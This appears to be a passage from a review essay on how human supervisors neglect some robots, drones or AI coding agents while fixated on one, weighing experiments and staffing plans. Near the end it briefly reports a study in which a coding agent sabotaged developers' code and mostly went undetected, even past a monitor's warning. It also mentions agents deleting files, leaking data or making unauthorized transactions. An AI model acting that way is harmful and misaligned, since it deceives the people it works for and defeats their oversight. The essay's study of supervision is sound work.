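The researchers estimated all four from the play of 16 people, then held the first three fixed and searched for a better version of the fourth. To keep the search manageable, they sorted robots into five states, such as waiting for a destination or needing a new route, and looked for the best priority order in each minute of the game. Robots that were making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible orders per minute and 24⁸, or about 110 billion, schedules for the whole mission. They chose a schedule using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far.

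With eight robots, many operators sent too many into the maze late in the game and then spent the last minute trying to get them out. The chosen schedule corrected this mistake by giving low priority to sending robots in during the final three minutes. The model predicted that operators who followed it would collect more than one extra object and lose fewer than half as many robots, a gain of nearly three points.

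Twelve new people then played with eight robots in each of three modes. In manual mode they picked robots themselves. In guided mode the software highlighted its recommendations in orange. In automatic mode they pressed a button marked "Next" and the software picked the robot.

The predicted gain didn't appear. Average scores were lowest in automatic mode, and the differences between modes were not significant (*p* = 0.61). The statistical test seems to have treated the 36 games as played by 36 different people, which makes it less sensitive than a test that compares each person with themselves. But a more sensitive test wouldn't change the averages, so it could hardly have shown a three-point gain.

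The main reason seems to be that the first three parts of the model didn't stay fixed. People spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction in automatic mode than in manual mode, apparently because they needed time to understand the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. An operator who makes 50 interactions in an eight-minute mission would lose 80 seconds, a sixth of the total. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer times into the model, its predictions matched the results well. This is the best evidence that losing the choice slows people down, although the unfamiliar order could also explain the delay.

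Small changes in equipment can make such models inaccurate. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade accidentally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and the average city search fell from 20 seconds to 15. The model's forecasts of the score were badly wrong until the researchers corrected for the change.

People in guided mode followed the recommendations about 60% of the time. In manual mode, without recommendations, their choices matched the schedule about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices. Eight of the 12 liked guided mode best and eight liked automatic mode least, though they rated their workload lowest in automatic mode. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators, not dictate to them. Guided mode brought no significant gain, however, so the scores don't establish that guidance works either.

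The study counted lost robots but didn't report how long robots waited for attention. Several participants did say the highlighting drew their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed, as a remedy for tunneling should. In automatic mode, by contrast, the operator decided when to press "Next" and could stay with one robot indefinitely.

### Agents that give advice

Later researchers have mostly built software that recommends an action and leaves the operator free to ignore it. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, tested such agents with more than 150 people, who operated simulated and physical robots in search and rescue and warehouse tasks. For each action the operator could take now, the agent estimates how long it will take, what the robots will do in the meantime and how much the team will achieve. It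 repeats these estimates for a limited number of further steps, then recommends the action with the highest expected total achievement.

Teams did significantly better with the advice. In the warehouse, simple advice based on a short look ahead could be worse than advice based on deeper planning, but technically minded operators followed the simple advice more often. An agent may therefore do better with a slightly worse plan that people accept. *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration using Advising* reports tests with more than 100 operators, but it is a shorter account of the same project, so the two shouldn't count as independent successes. The main result is team performance, which could improve even if neglected robots waited just as long.

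Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, adapted the idea to six simulated drones searching a town. They recorded a small number of people doing the task, then generated about 1,000 variations on those sessions with simulated operators who matched the recorded speeds and error rates. A model trained on the results estimated the long-term value of each possible action, and the agent listed the three best for the operator.

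In the final test, human operators each flew two missions with the agent and two without. With the agent, they found 20% more targets and scanned 26.2% more of the area, and their workload ratings hardly changed. The evidence for the extra targets is modest because the *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better attention to the drones. The agent also recommended changes to search settings, such as altitude, speed and the confidence threshold for reporting a target. Operators adjusted these settings or an area's difficulty rating 6.75 times per mission with the agent and 2.25 times without it. Better settings would help the whole fleet even if the operator divided attention between drones as before.

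Two features of the agent bear on neglect. It told operators about drones that had stopped making progress but had sent no alarm, and it favored malfunctions when it ranked alerts. Barr and colleagues justified the ranking with their recordings, in which operators who took longer to deal with a stuck drone typically found fewer targets. This is a correlation, and slow or overloaded operators would both take longer with stuck drones and find fewer targets. They didn't report whether stuck drones waited less time for attention when the agent was running.

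Operators can also miss advice. In a preliminary version, the agent's messages appeared in a separate tab, and operators who felt pressed by the drones' alerts often missed important messages. Barr and colleagues moved the messages and alerts into one list with two colors.

### Optimized schedules and requests for help

Looking several steps ahead quickly becomes impractical as a fleet grows, because the number of possible combinations multiplies. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, avoid this by giving each robot its own score, the Whittle index. Suppose that an operator's help had a price per time step. Helping a stuck robot would be worthwhile at a low price but not at a high enough one, and the robot's index is the price at which helping and not helping are equally good. The software sends operators to the robots with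 the highest indices. It calculates each index separately, so doubling the fleet only doubles the computation.

In numerical simulations with no human participants, this method came close to the best possible schedule and beat rules that looked one or two steps ahead. The total it minimizes can include a penalty for idle robots, so it can account for neglect. But the simulated operators always go where the software sends them, and they can switch robots at every step without losing time. Given Crandall's experiment, the assumption that switching takes no time is the most likely to fail with real operators.

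A robot could also decide for itself when to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) includes a physical study in which people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They gave it waypoints when it needed them and checked the objects it had detected. The study used only one robot, so it could not test whether supervisors neglect the rest of a fleet. Even if each request is well timed for its own robot, requests from twenty robots acting independently could arrive in a cluster.

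### Moving the operator automatically

The clearest success for software that takes the decision away from people comes from Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*. Their system learns from the operator's own choices. Twelve people first managed four robots in a video-game maze, few enough to watch all at once, and the software recorded which one they took control of at each moment. It then fitted a score *φ* for each robot's situation, on the assumption that the chance of picking robot *i* is

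*P*(*i*) = *e*^*φ*(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ *e*^*φ*(*sⱼ*),

where *sᵢ* is the robot's position, direction and health. If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, the model expects the operator to pick them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The same people then managed 12 robots, either choosing freely which robot to attend to or having the software move them every 15 time steps to whichever robot scored highest. The teams performed significantly better with automatic switching, and people found the work easier. A demonstration with three small physical robots and a switch every five seconds also went well, but its only operator was one of the researchers.

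This seems to contradict Crandall's result, and so does a pilot test in which Swamy and colleagues only highlighted the recommended robot. People found the highlighting confusing and preferred the automatic switch. The results may differ because the software imitated each operator's priorities, so its choices would seldom have conflicted with the operator's plan. Or the robots' situations may have been simple enough to take in at a glance, so that switching to an unexpected one disrupted operators little. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

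Of these systems that were tested with real people, Swamy's is also the only one that takes the operator off a robot whether or not the operator has finished. Each robot's score depends only on that robot's situation, so the model has no term for reluctance to leave the current one. The model could still learn bad priorities from an operator who chooses poorly with four robots.

The experiment measured the whole team's reward, not how long each robot went without help, so it doesn't show directly that the switching reduced neglect. Interruptions also did little harm in the game, because a robot carried on under its own control, however imperfectly, when the software moved the operator away. A delivery vehicle halfway through backing out of a tight space would need to stop safely before the software moved its operator away.

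## Does the problem appear in working fleets of vehicles and AI agents?

Most of the evidence on fixation comes from simulators, and there is much less from working fleets. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising several drones and found no field studies in which the vehicles flew missions like those planned for real operations. The closest thing to a field report of fixation is a software developer's account of running several AI coding agents and sometimes missing alerts while absorbed in one of them.

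### Backlogs and staffing ratios

A company can easily record how long its vehicles wait for help, but a long wait doesn't show that anyone was fixated. Suppose an operator handles each request in two minutes on average and never stays longer than necessary. If requests arrive at random, one every four minutes on average, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of two minutes. If they arrive every two and a half minutes, the average wait is eight minutes, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. A second operator sharing the same queue would cut the eight-minute wait to about 23 seconds.

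If fixation on some vehicles adds 15 seconds to the operator's average job, the average wait in such a queue rises from 8 minutes to 20. A 20-minute wait could therefore mean that there are too few operators, that they stay slightly too long with some vehicles, or both. Fixation is a more likely explanation if vehicles also wait a long time in quiet periods, or if an operator stays with one vehicle while a more urgent request is on the screen.

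The number of vehicles per person is also hard to interpret without knowing how much help each vehicle needs. If each of 40 robotaxis needs two minutes of remote help every four hours, one person can handle them all and be busy a third of the time. If each needs two minutes every hour, the work exceeds what one person can do, however well they divide their attention.

### What the US Air Force planned

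The U.S. military was short of pilots, so it became interested in having one pilot fly several drones. In a briefing, the U.S. Air Force (2009) projected that it could staff 50 patrols with 150 pilots instead of 570. Only 125 of the 420 pilots saved would come from having pilots fly more than one patrol at a time. Automating half of the patrols would save 225, and the other 70 were pilots for aircraft in transit. The plan left 25 pilots to monitor the 25 automated patrols. Keeping one patrol staffed took ten pilots, so if the monitors worked similar shifts, each would have to watch about ten patrols at once.

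*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011) describes a computer model that estimates the workload of one pilot controlling up to four Predator drones. The model scores the mental demands of each task and adds to the total when simultaneous tasks compete for the same mental resources. McGrogan and Schneider used feedback from active Predator pilots to set 60 as the score above which performance might suffer over long periods.

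With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the score stayed below 25 for 91% of the time and never reached 60. With four aircraft on quiet missions, it was above 60 for 21% of the time. When one of the missions became more demanding, the score regularly exceeded 100, partly because of radio and other communication.

These results predict overload rather than tunneling. The model assumes that the pilot attempts every task, but a real pilot would postpone or drop some. The model therefore can't show what a pilot would do with the other aircraft when one needed full attention, or whether the pilot would return to them in time.

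McGrogan and Schneider also estimated that, compared with one aircraft per pilot, the Air Force would need 45% fewer pilots if each controlled two aircraft, 60% fewer with three and 67% fewer with four, assuming a pilot could handle that many. Most of the saving comes from the second aircraft, which adds little workload on quiet missions. The third and fourth save less and add much more work.

With one pilot for four aircraft, each aircraft would still have its own sensor operator, who controls the cameras, and its own mission intelligence coordinator, so the total crew on duty would fall only from twelve people to nine. These crew members also offer some protection against neglect that someone supervising eight delivery vehicles alone doesn't have. If the pilot becomes absorbed in one aircraft, the two people working with each of the others can speak up.

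### Handing over the other aircraft

McGrogan and Schneider describe a prototype control station with a second pilot's seat. During an emergency or a demanding mission, an on-call pilot could sit there and take over one or more of the aircraft.

Unlike an alarm, a handover to a reserve pilot can work even if the fixated pilot notices nothing, but only if that pilot doesn't have to start it. A pilot who has to ask for relief must first realize that the other aircraft need attention. It would be safer to hand over the other aircraft automatically whenever one has an emergency, or to let a sensor operator call the reserve pilot.

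The reserve could take either the troubled aircraft or the others. If the reserve takes the troubled one, they must learn about a developing problem in a hurry, while its original pilot, who knows most about it, moves on to something else. Taking the others is probably easier if they are flying without problems, though the reserve still needs time to learn where they are and what they are doing.

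One reserve may not be enough for a large group. If ten pilots share a reserve and each independently needs relief 5% of the time, at least two will need it at once about 9% of the time. Emergencies would overlap more often if they had a common cause, such as bad weather or a lost satellite link.

Air Force planners also restricted which missions a single crew could combine. According to the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), a long-term plan for remotely piloted aircraft, controlling several aircraft in the near term required:

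- a high level of autonomy;
- no use of lethal force;
- airspace with little threat from an enemy;
- targets that couldn't move, with no need to watch the people or activity around them.

These conditions mostly limit the arrangement to missions where a few minutes of neglect would do little harm, but they don't make a pilot less likely to fixate. They also show that the Air Force's plans for one pilot to control several aircraft were much more cautious in 2014 than the savings projected in 2009 might suggest.

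### Plans for a hundred delivery drones

When ASSURE published its report in 2022, the FAA's rules for commercial drones prohibited one person from operating several at once. The project was meant to help the FAA decide how to change that rule. In one of its two scenarios, a single supervisor working indoors was responsible for up to 100 delivery drones that flew independently. In the other, one person supervised up to 11 drones that started fires along a ridgeline, as firefighters do to control a larger fire.

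The delivery scenario goes far beyond the evidence. The studies that the ASSURE researchers reviewed used groups of two to twenty vehicles. Most participants had no drone-pilot certificate, and few studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft. There was also little research on multitasking or the order in which supervisors handle tasks, the subjects most relevant to tunneling.

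The researchers identified 38 unexpected events and ten distractions that the delivery supervisor might face. The project originally included a simulation with human participants, but a revised plan in 2021 dropped it and expanded the computer modeling. The results therefore can't show whether people would fixate on one drone among 100.

A supervisor of 100 drones would probably often be at risk of neglecting one drone while fixing another. If each drone needed help once every ten hours on average and a repair took six minutes, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the other 99 needed help before the repair was finished. To make such overlaps rare, the supervisor would need drones that seldom needed help, very short repairs, or colleagues who could take some of the requests.

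### Several operators sharing the same vehicles

Adding people doesn't always reduce neglect, because they have to coordinate with each other. Porat and colleagues, whose fault indicators cut detection times from minutes to seconds, also compared lone operators with teams in a realistic simulator. Experienced military drone operators watched a building through the drones' cameras, reported each vehicle that entered or left, and tracked suspicious ones.

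The teams had one operator for each drone. Some operators who worked alone had extra tools that could send a camera along a set path, return it to a list of points, or make one drone follow another.

| Drones and operators | Missed vehicles leaving | Missed vehicles entering | Reported a vehicle more than once | Time to settle into the mission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 drones, team of 2 | 2% | 3% | 15% | 10 min |
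| 2 drones, 1 operator | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6 min |
| 2 drones, 1 operator with tools | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2 min |
| 3 drones, team of 3 | 1% | 1% | 25% | 13 min |
| 3 drones, 1 operator with tools | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3.5 min |

With two drones, adding a second person barely helped. The team found the mission calm, even boring, while the lone operators found it challenging but manageable. With three drones, the team missed significantly fewer vehicles, even though only the lone operator had the tools. But the team reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once and took 13 minutes to settle.

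Neither arrangement worked well with four drones. Lone operators felt lost, and some stopped watching at least one of the camera pictures. This looks more like overload than fixation on a single drone, and ignoring a picture may have been a sensible way to cope. The team of four talked constantly and made many duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues considered the results too problematic to analyze.

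Only five to eight operators took part at each fleet size. The teams had as many people as drones, so the study doesn't show what happens when a few people share a large fleet, or when a reserve takes over during an emergency. But the teams took a long time to settle, and if operators need ten minutes to agree on who is doing what, a handover improvised during an emergency may come too late. Deciding in advance who takes which vehicle should make the handover faster.

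Another experiment compared splitting the work by task with giving it all to one person. Operators used a slow ground vehicle to inspect a border fence, watching for obstacles in its path and hazards on the fence. When one person drove and another observed, they identified obstacles in 4 seconds and missed 3%. When one person did both jobs, the time rose to 7 seconds and the miss rate to 6%. The time to identify a fence hazard rose more, from 3 seconds to 9.

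A person who only observed took 5 seconds to identify obstacles and missed 4% of them while watching five vehicles, nearly matching the two-person crew's performance with one. Only three people took part in the one-person conditions, and they may have improved with practice. Still, the result suggests another remedy for a delivery fleet. When vehicle 3 gets stuck, the supervisor could pass it to a colleague who specializes in driving stuck vehicles and keep watching the other seven. The two-person crew lost time whenever the observer had to tell the driver to stop, so the supervisor would need a quick way to stop any vehicle directly.

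Porat and colleagues aimed for a normal load of two drones per operator, with a third when necessary. They thought one person could supervise up to six if the drones monitored related areas.

### People who run several coding agents

Software developers have begun to supervise small fleets by running several AI coding agents at once on different tasks. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a research organization who regularly worked this way. Running three agents at a time was most common. People mostly started a second or third agent to fill the time while they waited for the first.

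All 14 interviewees said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle until its developer happened to look. One person running three agents described occasionally missing alerts when absorbed in one thread. This fits attentional tunneling, but it is one person's recollection. The interviews don't show how long the other agents waited or whether switching sooner would have been better.

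Poor displays and overload could also explain many of the missed signals. Four of the 14 gave each agent its own full screen, which hid the others. Long and colleagues also cite estimates that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while adults read about five, so a developer who tried to read everything would fall behind with just one agent.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works alongside a developer's usual coding software. It has three parts:

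- a planner that identifies which tasks depend on each other or would change the same files;
- a logger that records and summarizes each agent's work;
- a dashboard that shows every agent's status.

When an agent needs an answer, its card on the dashboard turns yellow and blinks, and the question appears next to it. The developer can click through to the agent's window and reply.

Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running several agents, tested ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with it and 20 minutes for another six without it. The order varied between participants. They gave the ratings below on a scale from 1 to 7.

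| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

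Participants completed tasks 63% faster with the tool, and the dashboard was its most popular part. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better attention. The planner also helped people divide the work and avoid conflicts between agents, and Long and colleagues tested the three parts only as a package. Participants used 41% more agents at their peak, which could account for much of the extra output by itself. The evidence that they noticed agents better comes from their own ratings, not from measurements of how long blocked agents waited. The experiment gives good evidence that the package speeds up short coding jobs, but only indirect evidence that it reduces neglect.

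The dashboard flags agents that have finished, hit an error, asked a question or become stuck, but an agent that is busy solving the wrong problem may do none of these things. A developer could respond promptly to every yellow card and still miss such an agent. Participants weren't required to review the code, and one said the tool made them less likely to inspect an agent's work closely.

Warnings don't guarantee a careful response either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. The developers mainly failed to examine one agent's work, rather than neglecting one agent in favor of another, so a better overview of the fleet wouldn't necessarily help.

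### Arguments about scarce attention

Other researchers expect these problems to grow as people supervise more agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds, and so has to decide which agents deserve attention. Foster recommends clear rules for when an agent should stop and ask a person. These rules have to balance the downsides of interrupting against the risk of letting the agent continue.

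Such rules could reduce how often people need to check on their other agents, but they don't solve tunneling. An agent that stops and asks still has to wait if its supervisor is absorbed in another agent's problem.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They are concerned, among other things, that people who approve request after request stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They recommend training people to recognize fatigue, rotating them between jobs and giving them ways to keep their skills.

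This inattention is closer to boredom than to fixation. Rotation might keep a tired supervisor alert, but it wouldn't draw a developer away from an absorbing bug halfway through a shift. Some ParallelPilot users said they thought less hard or lost their own mental picture of the work, which fits the concern about weakened skills. But they had used it for only a 20-minute session, so their comments are little evidence of long-term effects. Both papers are arguments about how to design and manage AI systems, and neither measures how often people neglect one agent while working with another.

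### How long a unit can wait

A blocked coding agent usually wastes only time, so a developer can often ignore it for longer than a pilot could ignore an aircraft. Suppose a developer works closely with one agent while three others run, and each of the three stops with a question every ten minutes on average. Looking at all three takes a minute, because the developer has to remember what each was doing. If a minute of delay to the main job matters ten times as much as a minute of idleness for one of the other agents, the best interval between looks, by the earlier formula, is about eight minutes. A developer who ignores the other agents for that long is therefore not necessarily tunneling. If both kinds of delay matter equally, the best interval falls to about two and a half minutes.

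This calculation doesn't cover an agent that keeps working in the wrong direction. The developer may have to undo everything it has done since the mistake, and some actions can't be undone. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents that delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorized financial transactions. Eight minutes without supervision could be much too long for an agent that can do these things.

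The harm from neglecting an agent or a vehicle depends on what it does when nobody is watching. An agent that has to pause before any irreversible step can wait safely, and its developer loses only time. A delivery vehicle can often stop, but it may then block a driveway or a road. A drone can circle, but only until it runs low on fuel or battery power.
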